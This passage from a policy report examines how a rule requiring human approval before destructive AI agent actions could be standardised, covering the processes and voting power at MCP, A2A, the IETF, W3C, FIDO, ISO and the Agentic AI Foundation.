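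DAWN held a BoF in Vienna on 21 July. According to the IETF's minutes, Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that it would solve the really easy problem and had no plan for anything difficult. Hayes reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the IETF did not adopt the charter that week. On 31 August Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked a later draft with questions about its scope, and the IETF published his questions with the ballot. The steering group approved the charter on 22 October.

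IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the approved text, limits DAWN to specifying how a client obtains minimal public information about an agent, such as its address, protocol and services. It excludes identity management, trust evaluation and all communication after discovery. DAWN could help the assistant find the bookkeeping firm's agent, but it does not govern what happens when that agent deletes a file.

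Wang's gateway project, DMSC, also met in Vienna, in a session that wasn't intended to form a group. Its request, IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)*, asked whether agent gateways are necessary and whether they need a new architecture. As of August, IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (dmsc)* listed only that meeting. A gateway would be a sensible place to check for an approval, but companies can already do that with the gateways AAIF hosts.

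The effort most relevant to the confirmation rule started later. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a common format for records that connect what a user wanted, who delegated what to whom, and what the agents did. Existing logs each cover part of this, and they aren't compatible across companies. On 6 July the IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a BoF, but AUDIT later got one in San Francisco. The IETF set aside half an hour on the agenda for scope and charter and banned presentations of solutions. A working group could define what a record of approval must contain, which would help the investigator who has the invoice server's log but nothing from the client.

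Flanagan attended the identity sessions in San Francisco and came away worried about privacy (*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, 2026). Records that link an agent's actions across services could let someone work out what its user was trying to do, such as finding a new job without the current employer noticing. Flanagan points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. An approval record should likewise prove the approval without revealing more of the user's identity than the server needs.

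The IETF has a session called dispatch, which directs new proposals to a suitable group when they don't clearly belong to one. The materials from its Vienna meeting include a dispatch presentation called "Authorization Evidence for High-Risk Actions". The presentation's subject is close enough to the confirmation rule that anyone proposing the rule should contact the presenters before writing a rival draft.

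### What W3C community groups can publish

W3C's agent work is mostly in community groups. Five supporters are enough to create one, and anyone can join without paying for W3C membership. A community group can publish specifications, test suites and reports whenever its participants are ready, but it can't publish a W3C standard. For that, a working group with a charter reviewed by W3C's members has to take up the text, collect evidence of working implementations and put the text through formal review. Patent protection is also weaker than in a working group, because a community group's participants at first license only their own contributions.

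The AI Agent Protocol Community Group works on how agents discover, identify and collaborate with one another on the web. Its mailing list, W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025), shows meetings in October and November 2025 and a message seeking one more supporter for a second group, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group. That group's draft charter covers shared meanings for delegation, intent, capabilities and logs.

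A community group could usefully define "destructive". MCP's hint covers everything from overwriting a draft to emptying an archive. If the definition distinguished reversible from permanent deletion, clients could ask users for confirmation less often. But it would have no force until MCP's maintainers or a large client developer adopted it.

W3C's influence comes mainly through browsers. Its Web Machine Learning Community Group has been drafting WebMCP, an interface that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. If the invoice folder were a website and the assistant worked inside the browser, the confirmation rule would have to be in WebMCP as well as MCP.

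### FIDO and the proof of a user's intent

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device. Apple, Google and Microsoft build passkeys into their systems, so a FIDO specification can reach most phones and laptops.

A passkey proves that someone logged in, but the confirmation rule requires more than that. At FIDO's Authenticate conference this year, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov said an agent may show that its user authenticated with a valid passkey even though nobody has verified the user's specific intent. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) also reported that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned that policies for agents must avoid exhausting people with consent requests.

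Payments are the first area where FIDO has a protocol to work with. Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since transferred it to FIDO. AP2 is built around "mandates", signed records of what the user authorised. In Google's original design, a user who is present sees the final cart and signs it with a key on their device. A user who will be away signs a mandate in advance, with conditions such as what to buy and a maximum price. The merchant and the payment companies can then check the mandate instead of relying on the agent's account of what the user wanted.

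This is the strongest version of the confirmation rule, applied to purchases. Payments are an easier case because a disputed charge costs a known company money. At the same conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson noted that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. No card network covers the loss when an agent deletes a file. To extend the rule beyond payments, FIDO would have to define a mandate for other operations, and tool server operators would need their own reasons to require one.

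The OpenID Foundation covers the related subject of login. It maintains OpenID Connect, which is behind many "sign in with" buttons, and has a community group on identity for AI agents. An older specification, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, finished in 2021, may be more useful here. It lets an application ask a login service to contact the user on a separate device, usually a phone, and wait for the answer. The application never handles the user's response, so a careless or hijacked application can't invent it.

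### ITU and ISO/IEC

The ITU and ISO are poor places to start the confirmation rule, because neither controls the text of MCP or A2A and both take years to produce a standard. ITU standards have the most influence over telecoms operators and the governments that buy from them. Taddei urged the Vienna BoF to use the ITU's work on agents and not to redefine identity and terminology, which others were already defining.

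ISO develops its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a committee called SC 42. The committee's most widely used standard is probably ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Auditors can certify organisations against it. A standard of this kind could require a company to have a policy on human approval and keep evidence that staff follow it. The company might then configure its assistants differently, but the protocol messages they send would not change.

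ISO is more useful at the end of the process. The Linux Foundation can submit finished specifications to ISO and IEC for approval. It did so with SPDX, a format for listing software components, which became an international standard in 2021. A confirmation rule that already worked in MCP could follow the same route if government buyers wanted an ISO number.

### Where to take each version of the rule

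The weakest version, stronger wording about prompts, would change a few words on the tools page, and only MCP's maintainers can make that change.

The required approval field should also start with MCP, probably as an extension. A2A would need a matching extension so that the bookkeeping firm's agent could pass the request back to the assistant. If agentproto gets a charter that still covers confirmation, it could define one meaning of "approved" for both protocols. There's little reason to wait for the charter, because the IETF generally works best with a design people have already tried.

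The work on signed approval has to be divided among several bodies. The OAuth group is the right one to tie permission to a single operation, and it has already done much of that work. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, lets an application describe in detail what it wants permission for, such as these twelve files and no others. FIDO is the natural body to handle the user's signature. AUDIT, if it becomes a working group, could standardise the record. MCP's maintainers would then only have to specify how a server asks for the approval and how the client returns it.

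A server operator can build a rough version today without any of these bodies. When MCP's URL form of elicitation sends the user to the server's page, the page can request a passkey and include the digest of the call in the data the passkey signs. But the passkey prompt shows only which site is asking, not which files the call will delete, so the user has to trust the page's description. W3C's draft standard Secure Payment Confirmation addresses the same problem for purchases by having the browser itself display the payee and the amount and include them in the signed data. There is no equivalent for deleting files, and creating one would require W3C, FIDO and at least one browser maker.

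## How a proposed rule is adopted or refused

The bodies that control parts of the confirmation rule differ most in who can say no to a proposal. In MCP, eight people vote on proposals. At the IETF, anyone with an email address can raise an objection that the group must answer. At W3C, a browser maker can stop a proposal by declining to build it.

### From idea to final text in MCP

MCP had no formal way of deciding changes until July 2025. In *Model Context Protocol Governance*, Soria Parra (2025) argued that outsiders couldn't see how the project made decisions and had no defined way to influence them. Changes now go through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes a change and the reasons for it. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, contributors can make corrections and clarifications as ordinary edits, but a change needs a SEP if it alters message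 formats, breaks older software or is likely to be controversial. Mandatory confirmation prompts would certainly be controversial, so they would need a SEP.

The author first needs a sponsor, normally the MCP working group that covers the subject. The Core Maintainers, who steer the specification, can also sponsor a SEP, but generally only for their own proposals.

Working groups decide by lazy consensus, so silence counts as agreement. *MCP Group Governance and Charter Template* (Soria Parra and Novotny, 2025) gives members at least ten days to respond to a significant proposal. One member can block it by documenting an objection, but must offer an alternative or say what would resolve the problem. The group then votes. Half its active members must take part, and a simple majority is enough for most matters. Newcomers can join the discussion immediately, but full membership takes three months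 of sustained participation. A safety organisation that arrives with a finished draft and no history in the group will therefore depend on other people to defend the draft.

Before the Core Maintainers accept a SEP, someone has to build a working prototype that reviewers can run. The sponsor then opens a seven-day vote. Acceptance requires yes votes from more than half of all the Core Maintainers, not just of those who vote. The Model Context Protocol's governance page lists eight, including two Lead Maintainers, so a proposal needs five yes votes. If neither side gets five, the SEP returns to draft.

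An accepted SEP is not yet part of the protocol. The author has to write the specification text and complete a reference implementation, and any change in observable behaviour needs a conformance test. The Model Context Protocol's rules for these tests require an entry for every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal. Software that fails a SHOULD check gets only a warning. Once the sponsor has verified all this, the SEP becomes "Final".

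| Stage | Who can stop the proposal | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | Working group lead | Doesn't fit the roadmap. The author can appeal to the Core Maintainers |
| Waiting for a sponsor | Core Maintainers | No sponsor after 180 days. The proposal can be revived |
| Working group decision | A majority, after any member forces a vote | Documented objections |
| Core Maintainer vote | Four of the eight, by withholding support | No prototype, little benefit or support, poor fit with MCP's design |
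| After the vote | Lead Maintainers, by veto | None specified, but the project expects public reasons |
| Completion | Sponsor | Missing text, implementation or tests |

Timing can also keep a proposal out of a release. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced in November that new versions would normally appear every March and September. Each proposal must be Final by the "soft freeze", two and a half months before release, or wait for a later one. After the freeze, the maintainers accept only repairs, and in the last month only critical fixes.

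### Core text or an optional extension

The SEP guidelines advise authors to try an idea as an extension first where they can. Extensions have their own maintainers and, according to the announcement of the July release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), their own version numbers. An official extension needs one accepted SEP to reach "Beta" and another to reach "Stable", and both get the same review as a change to the core, so extensions are not an easier route to official status.

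The advantage is that an extension can't break software that ignores it, though careless developers can ignore it too.

An extension can later become part of the core. Tasks, a feature for long-running work, started as an experimental part of the core in November 2025 and became an extension in 2026. The project expects more work towards returning Tasks to the core, according to its roadmap updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The confirmation rule could also start as an extension and move into the core once several large clients had used it.

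### How A2A decides

AAIF's governing board controls money and admits new projects, but leaves technical decisions to the projects. A2A has its own technical steering committee, whose members in August 2025 came from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Anyone can open an issue or propose an edit on GitHub. The committee tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by majority vote. A2A only recently joined AAIF, so these rules may have changed, and the project's governance file has the current ones.

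Any of those companies could reasonably object to the work of supporting a new core field in all three connection methods if the field were useful for only one kind of task.

Nobody needs the committee's permission to publish an A2A extension. An extension's author gives it a web address as its identifier. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its agent card, and can mark an extension there as required. The bookkeeping firm could therefore insist on proof of approval from every agent that sends it a deletion job, and turn away those that don't support the extension. The committee's approval would make the extension official, which would help with adoption.

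### Rough consensus at the IETF

An IETF specification begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post, even without support from others. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. The important step is adoption by a working group. The group's chairs ask the mailing list whether to adopt the draft, then judge the response. They can refuse a draft because it falls outside the group's charter or because too few people will work on it.

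From then on, the group controls the text and decides by rough consensus. Pete Resnick's 2014 guide, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the group has to address every objection but doesn't have to satisfy every objector. A hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. There may even be rough consensus with only five in favour, if the hundred against turned up just to be counted. If someone objected that users would approve prompts without reading them, supporters of the confirmation rule would have to change the design or explain why it was still worth having, even if they were in the majority.

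When the chairs think the draft is ready, they issue a last call within the group. A member of the IETF's steering group then reviews the text and opens another last call to the whole IETF for at least two weeks. Specialist reviewers usually check the draft for security problems, and every document must include a section on security. The steering group then ballots on the document. Any member can enter a "Discuss", which holds up the document until the member withdraws it, much as Roman Danyliw held up the charter for the agent discovery group. The steering group's criteria limit a Discuss to serious problems, such as a security hole or text too vague to implement consistently, so preferring another design isn't enough. If one member refuses to withdraw a Discuss, the others can resort to an alternative ballot.

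Anyone who thinks the process went wrong can appeal within two months. A dispute in a working group goes first to its chairs, then to the steering group member responsible for that working group, then to the full steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. The board can annul a decision and send it back.

The IETF doesn't usually require an implementation before it approves a first-stage standard, despite its creed about "running code". MCP is stricter. An IETF standard for approval records could be finished before any agent used it, which is a real possibility because few people offered to implement agentproto.

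### The Recommendation track at W3C

W3C calls its finished standards Recommendations. Members can object to a working group's scope when they review its charter. The group publishes drafts and must seek "wide review" from outsiders, including W3C's specialists in privacy, security, accessibility and internationalisation. These reviewers have no automatic veto, but the group must show how it handled their comments before W3C's staff let the draft advance to Candidate Recommendation.

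A privacy reviewer might ask what a website learns from an approval prompt. If the browser sent the site a signed record each time the user refused a deletion, the site could learn about the user's habits from a feature meant to protect the user. The group could fix that fairly easily in a draft, but it would be much harder to fix once browsers had shipped the feature.

The group must next show implementation experience, normally through two independent implementations of each feature that pass the same tests. Without them, the group has to drop the feature or wait. For the confirmation rule, it would probably have to persuade at least two browser makers to implement it, and each could delay the standard without filing an objection.

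An individual who thinks a group has made a serious mistake can register a Formal Objection, which should give technical or procedural reasons and suggest changes that would resolve it. W3C's staff first look for a compromise. If they fail, a council drawn mainly from W3C's two elected advisory bodies upholds or overrules the objection. A small organisation can use this process to make W3C answer its argument, but the process can't force browser makers to implement the outcome.

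### A safety change that MCP adopted

In March 2025, MCP added optional authorisation based on OAuth. Before a client can use OAuth, the login service must be able to identify it. This is hard in MCP because a user may connect an assistant to a server whose operator has never heard of that assistant. The March version recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its details to the login service on first contact and receives an identifier.

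Login services then had to store a growing number of registrations and rely on whatever information the clients supplied about themselves. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes this problem at the code-hosting company, where each user might connect several clients, each needing its own registration.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, July 2025) proposed using a web address as the client's identifier. The client's developer publishes a small file at that address with the client's name and the addresses to which the login service may return the user. The login service fetches the file and checks that the details match. An operator can accept any client, or only those from domains it trusts, without registering them beforehand.

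The proposal described several weaknesses in the new method. A malicious program on the user's computer could still impersonate a genuine desktop client, as it could under the old method. A login service that fetches files from addresses supplied by strangers also has to guard against harmful addresses. A third registration method might make MCP's already difficult authorisation rules harder to follow. Carleton and Parecki wrote that the project shouldn't adopt the method unless it was clearly the better option for most developers. They also considered requiring every client to register in advance, but thought this would be unpleasant for developers and users. They judged another alternative, client certificates, impractical in an open system.

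Compatibility helped a great deal, because the SEP made the new method a SHOULD and reduced dynamic registration to a MAY. Existing software kept working, and each login service could switch when it was ready. The SEP also used a mechanism that Parecki had already been developing at the IETF. IETF slides from that autumn show that the OAuth working group had adopted the draft and that MCP planned to include it in the release of 25 November 2025. MCP went ahead before the IETF had finished and accepted the risk that the details might change.

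Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) marks dynamic registration as deprecated. A client should first use any details it has registered in advance, then a metadata document, and use dynamic registration only if the login service doesn't support metadata documents. The metadata document, which is the safer method, became the recommended one in about four months. Because MCP requires at least twelve months before removal, dynamic registration will probably remain available until at least the September 2027 release, nearly two years after the recommendation changed.

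### A restriction that Anthropic refused

MCP also lets a client start a server as a program on the user's computer by running a command from its configuration. The project had already accepted one safety rule about this, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), which required clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. Two popular code editors, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, already did so. The rule did not change any protocol messages or break any servers.

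In April 2026 the security company OX Security called for much tighter limits. It reported in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that, in many products built on MCP, outsiders could influence the launch configuration and run their own commands. OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, and it had carried out the attack on six live platforms.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival security product, lists the four changes that OX wanted. Clients would start servers from a manifest, a fixed description of the program, instead of from any command. They would block high-risk programs by default. Users would have to opt in explicitly to launches whose details could vary. And marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity someone had verified. Together these would have largely confined ordinary clients to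 verified local servers.

Anthropic declined. According to the same post, it replied that running a command was an explicit part of the design and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX also says Anthropic considered developers responsible for checking any input that reached the command. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two widely used toolkits, gave similar answers. Under Model Context Protocol's related security policy, the SDK doesn't try to protect the client from a malicious local server, because such a server can already run any code once someone starts it. Anyone who wants isolation has to provide it separately.

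That reasoning is sound when a user has chosen to run a bad server, but less convincing when an application has let a stranger's input reach the launch command without any choice by the user. Anthropic could fairly call that a bug in the application, but OX found it in so many applications that a safer default in the shared code looks worthwhile. One of the products OX broke into had tried to filter the input. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which gives Anthropic's view some support because it suggests that developers can make launches safe under the existing design.

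The full restriction would have required developers to write manifests for thousands of published servers, as well as for private ones inside companies and test versions on programmers' own machines, because existing local servers start from commands. Somebody would also have had to run the verification and handle developers who were rejected. A project gets a change to the official SDKs only when it updates its SDK, so the change would not have protected every project built on them instantly, as OX argued it would. After the update, the project's servers might no longer have started. The explicit opt-in would have broken much less and could have been proposed separately.

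OX also took its case to Anthropic as a security report, although MCP by then belonged to the foundation, as Tom's Hardware noted. A company answering a security report decides whether the behaviour is a defect, whereas a sponsored SEP would have required the Core Maintainers to vote and record their reasons. The result might have been the same, but the next person to propose a restriction would have known which parts the maintainers could accept. The only visible concession was that the security guidance now advises caution with local servers.

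### Taking the confirmation rule through MCP

Delimarsky's SEP is a useful precedent for the confirmation rule because it made human approval mandatory even though servers can't check for it. But that SEP had no sponsor or reference implementation, and the project has since tightened its rules. Today a proposal that only required a prompt would still need a prototype. It might be exempt from the conformance test, which applies only to behaviour visible in the protocol.

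The version with a required approval field is harder to get adopted but more useful. Its supporters would have to demonstrate a client that asks the user and attaches the approval, and a server that rejects a call without an approval. An automated test could confirm that the server also rejects an approval for different files. The test couldn't confirm that a person saw the prompt, so the test file would have to list that requirement as a documented exclusion.

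Choosing a working group is currently awkward because the roadmap assigns the form of tool calls to a Core Primitives group and agents' authority to an Agent Identity group, and both are still forming. Agent Identity seems the better fit. The roadmap mentions a way to prove that a human is present as possible later work for that group, and Delimarsky is one of the two Core Maintainers responsible for the area. A proposal outside the roadmap's priorities can still succeed, but it waits longer and must meet a higher standard.

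A proposal could not realistically make the March 2027 release, whose soft freeze falls in mid-January. Ten days for the working group, two weeks' notice of the review meeting and a seven-day vote would take all of December, and that doesn't include time to write the final text or settle disagreements. For the September release, planning begins in late January, reviews start in late March and the soft freeze comes in mid-July. Supporters could spend the winter building a prototype and collecting evidence to answer likely objections.

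| Likely objection | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Prompts are the host's business | A working field that the server checks, plus the precedent on local installation |
| Servers can already ask the user | Examples of servers that do this in incompatible ways, or don't do it at all |
| Too many tools count as destructive | A survey of popular servers showing which tools have labels and how accurate those are |
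| People will approve without reading | A trial that counts prompts per day and how many planted mistakes users catch |
| Older clients will stop working | Tests with existing clients, and an extension that servers can adopt gradually |
| A client can fake the approval | An honest statement of this limit, and tests showing that altered or reused approvals fail |
| Many agents run with nobody present | Figures on unattended deletions, and a tested way to approve a limited job in advance |

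Unattended agents will probably be the hardest problem. According to the roadmap, MCP's authorisation was designed for a person with a browser, but more and more requests come from agents acting for someone who isn't there. If an agent were tidying the invoice folder at three in the morning, a strict confirmation rule would stop the job until its user woke up. MCP's developers are drafting a file-transfer extension that requires the user's approval when a user is present and otherwise leaves the decision to "agent policy". Copying that wording would make the confirmation rule easier to pass, but a developer could then avoid every prompt by declaring the agent unattended.

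A better exception would let the user approve a job beforehand, within limits the server can check, such as using only draft invoices from last year, handling no more than fifty files, and finishing before Friday. The server would refuse anything beyond those limits until the user returned. This would take more work to build than a yes-or-no field, and some maintainers may think it belongs in OAuth, which can already describe detailed permissions. Supporters should bring a prototype that uses OAuth for the limits and keeps the MCP part small, because the registration change passed in much the same way.

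## Who holds the votes and the vetoes

A proposal to change MCP needs yes votes from five of eight people, and two of those eight can appoint or dismiss the other six. Someone who read only the rules for proposals would miss this power to appoint and dismiss, because such powers are usually in a charter or on a page about roles.

The most useful charter clauses for judging influence cover who fills each seat, how long they keep it, who can remove them and who can change the rules. The statements about openness and neutrality that charters tend to open with are little help. Many vetoes are narrower than they sound, so it helps to check exactly which decisions each one covers.

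### The eight companies on AAIF's board

AAIF's charter divides member organisations into platinum, gold, silver and associate tiers, and allows at most eight platinum members. All eight platinum places have been full since the launch in December 2025. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board. Gold members share one seat, and silver and associate members have none, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who compared the charter with those of similar funds. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists Shopify as the current holder of the gold seat.

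| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Votes on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, closed to new members | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One for the whole tier |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation lists its dues on its membership page. A gold member pays more than half as much as a platinum member and gets a share in one of nine votes.

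AAIF also has a technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews their applications. Each platinum member appoints one person to it, and there are no other seats. AAIF lists a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft. The same eight companies fill 16 of the 17 seats on the board and the committee combined.

David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs the board, sees the foundation as more open than this. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) wrote that Shopify's arrival strengthened "inclusive, community-driven governance". He also pointed out that anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and that members of every tier can join the foundation's seven working groups. One group covers how agents can act independently while keeping a human in the loop. These arrangements do give more people access, but the working groups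 can only send proposals to the board and the committee.

Neither the board nor the committee votes on MCP's specification, so the confirmation rule would never come before them. They would matter to someone who wanted a foundation-wide policy, such as requiring every hosted project to document how it handles human approval.

### The start-up veto

Some platinum members could block a policy like that under a clause that Bucknall and colleagues found in no comparable fund. For a three-year "startup period", platinum members that have contributed projects to AAIF can veto charter amendments, new rules or policies, an increase in the number of platinum places, and the admission of more projects. If the period runs from the launch, it ends in December 2028.

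Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. Each contributed one of the three founding projects and can use the veto alone. So any one of them could block a foundation-wide policy on human approval, even if the other eight board votes were in favor.

Google's position is less certain. It created A2A and is a platinum member, but it gave A2A to the Linux Foundation before AAIF existed. Axios described the later move to AAIF as a transfer from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio. On a literal reading, the Linux Foundation, not Google, contributed A2A to AAIF. Bucknall and colleagues wrote after the move and counted A2A among AAIF's projects, but left Google off their list. That fits the literal reading but doesn't settle it, because they don't discuss the point. Anyone whose plans depend on the answer can ask the foundation how it interprets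 "contributed".

The clause also makes the group hard to enlarge. Another platinum member could presumably gain the veto by contributing a project, but any existing holder could block that project's admission.

### The same members under other charters

AAIF's terms are unusual among the many funds of this type that the Linux Foundation runs. The closest comparisons are the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes and other software for running services in data centres, and the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after a widely used library for building AI models. Both have paid membership tiers, and both give board seats to silver members and to people who represent the technical work.

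AAIF had at least 22 gold members by August 2026: Shopify, the 18 that Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in February, and three more in Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). It also gained 79 silver members in February alone. CNCF gives gold members one seat for every five, up to three, while the PyTorch Foundation gives them one for every three. Both give silver members one seat for every ten, up to three. The table estimates how many seats AAIF's members would get under each set of rules.

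| Board seats for | AAIF's rules | CNCF's rules | PyTorch Foundation's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 platinum members | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 22 gold members | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 79 silver members | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Associate members | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Developers, users and technical bodies | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Platinum share of votes | 89% | 44% | 40% |

Under either of the other charters, AAIF's platinum members would need support from at least one other voter to win a vote. The calculation slightly understates the power platinum members could have under those charters, because neither limits their number and more companies could buy platinum memberships.

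The four board seats in CNCF's last category go to the chair of its technical committee, the chair of a body for organisations that use the software without selling it, and two developers elected by CNCF's projects. According to CNCF, the current board chair represents Kubernetes and works for Red Hat.

The technical committees also differ. On CNCF's 11-member committee, the board chooses six members, the user organisations choose two, the maintainers of established projects choose one, and those nine choose the remaining two. The board's six are a majority, so paying members still have considerable indirect influence. But CNCF (2019) added the maintainers' seat and the second user seat when it enlarged the committee from nine members, which suggests that these arrangements can loosen as a foundation grows. AAIF could do the same before the start-up period ends only if all three companies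 with a veto allowed it.

User organisations most resemble the operator of the invoice server, who has data to protect and doesn't sell agents. CNCF gives them an advisory body. AAIF has no separate category for them, though some of its members, including Bloomberg, probably think of themselves mainly as users.

Bucknall and colleagues also note that CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, while AAIF's has no section on values and no conflict-of-interest policy. The missing policy is the more serious omission, because a statement of values is hard to enforce, while a conflict policy could make a company's representative step aside when the board votes on that company's project.

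### MCP's two Lead Maintainers

None of these companies has a formal seat in MCP itself. Its governance page assigns every role to an individual, with no term limit. A maintainer who changes jobs therefore keeps their vote, and a company can gain a vote by hiring a maintainer.

Bucknall and colleagues found that all eight Core Maintainers work for AAIF's platinum members. At least three work for Anthropic: Paul Carleton and the two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Some foundations limit how many seats one company can fill. PQCA's *TAC Charter*, which governs a Linux Foundation fund for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, lets no company appoint more than two members of its technical council. Such a rule is harder to write for MCP because MCP doesn't recognise company seats.

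The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers and can appoint and remove Core Maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Model Context Protocol's page on roles describes Lead Maintainer as a founding role, held for life, with no path into it, but its holders have changed. Justin Spahr-Summers, who created MCP with Soria Parra, has given up the role, and in April 2026 the project announced that Delimarsky had moved up to it from Core Maintainer. If one Lead Maintainer leaves, the other chooses the replacement. The Core Maintainers choose only if both have left.

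A change to the governance rules needs the approval of two thirds of the Core Maintainers, which is six votes in a group of eight, and of the Linux Foundation company that legally houses MCP. The Lead Maintainers therefore can't rewrite the rules by themselves. The other six Core Maintainers can't either, even unanimously, because they have no right to put a change to the vote. The Lead Maintainers can also replace the people whose votes they need, which weakens the six-vote requirement as a check on them.

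Soria Parra (2025), in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, justified this arrangement by arguing that letting any maintainer propose amendments might make the project unstable, and that elections might be slow and disruptive when it had just lost a leader. Those are fair concerns for a young project, but the case for a comment period of only five days is weaker. Soria Parra argued that five days would cover at least one meeting of the Core Maintainers, but they meet every two weeks, so the period can begin and end between meetings.

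PyTorch also gives its lead maintainer the final say, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms, and the project has no permanent leader.

Under the confirmation rule, support from Anthropic's three maintainers therefore counts for more than three votes. Their votes and any two others are enough to satisfy the rule. If the three voted no and the other five voted yes, the vote would still pass, but the Lead Maintainers could then veto the result.

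The foundation would also offer little recourse against a decision about MCP's text. AAIF's technical committee has no power to overturn one, and the people who run its meetings would have helped make the decision. One of MCP's Lead Maintainers chairs the committee, and an MCP Core Maintainer co-chairs it. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a Core Maintainer, sits on both the committee and the governing board. MCP guards against conflicts of interest better within working groups, where a Core Maintainer who settles a dispute must not share an employer with anyone involved.

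### A2A's company seats

Unlike in MCP, companies rather than individuals hold the seats on the Agent2Agent (A2A) steering committee. Under A2A's governance document, each of the eight companies on the committee can appoint one employee and replace that employee at will.

| Company | A2A steering seat before the move | AAIF platinum member |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
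| Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, OpenAI | No | Yes |

When A2A moved to AAIF in August 2026, it kept a steering committee separate from MCP's, according to Forkast. The move alone therefore didn't give the platinum members seats on it. Someone who wants matching approval rules in both protocols has to persuade two largely different groups. The five companies that vote only on A2A mostly sell business software and networking equipment, and their customers would probably include the bookkeeping firm.

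Half of A2A's eight-member committee is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides most questions, so three companies can carry a vote at a meeting of four. An online vote needs five of the eight.

The company seats were meant to be temporary. The governance document describes them as a "startup phase", and the committee is supposed to choose a permanent arrangement, perhaps with elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) announced the project on 23 June 2025, so the new arrangement would take effect on 23 December 2026. The existing members decide what replaces them, so they could keep their seats. But under the same document, committee meetings are meant to be open to the public, and significant governance changes are supposed to be posted on GitHub with time for comment. That process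 is probably the best opportunity people outside the eight companies will get to ask for a seat for users, or for anyone else.

### A committee drawn by lot

The IETF chooses its leaders differently. Each year, a nominating committee with ten voting members fills about half the senior positions, including seats on the steering group, which can block a standard. The organisers draw the ten at random from volunteers who meet a participation test, such as having attended three of the last five meetings. Most appointees serve for two years.

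The committee's rules, published by the IETF in 2020 as RFC 8713, allow no more than two of the ten to have the same employer. Suppose 100 people volunteer and 30 of them work for one large company. Without the limit, the chance that exactly *k* of the ten come from that company is C(30, *k*) × C(70, 10 − *k*) ÷ C(100, 10), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With the limit, the organisers skip the company's third and later names and take the next eligible person.

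| Members from the company | No limit | Limit of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 24% | 86% |
| 3 to 5 | 59% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 4% | 0% |

Without the limit, a company with 30% of the volunteers would average three members and would control the committee about once every 26 years. With it, the average falls to 1.8 and control is impossible. Because the lottery alone makes control rare, the limit mainly prevents a large employer from having a regular advantage. It also makes flooding the pool with volunteers less useful.

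It doesn't prevent large employers from combining their votes. Three companies with two members each would have a majority of six, whereas a majority on AAIF's technical committee takes five companies. By that measure, AAIF's committee is harder to capture. But AAIF's eight companies keep their seats from year to year, while the IETF holds a new draw each time, so nobody can know in advance who will judge a leader's record.

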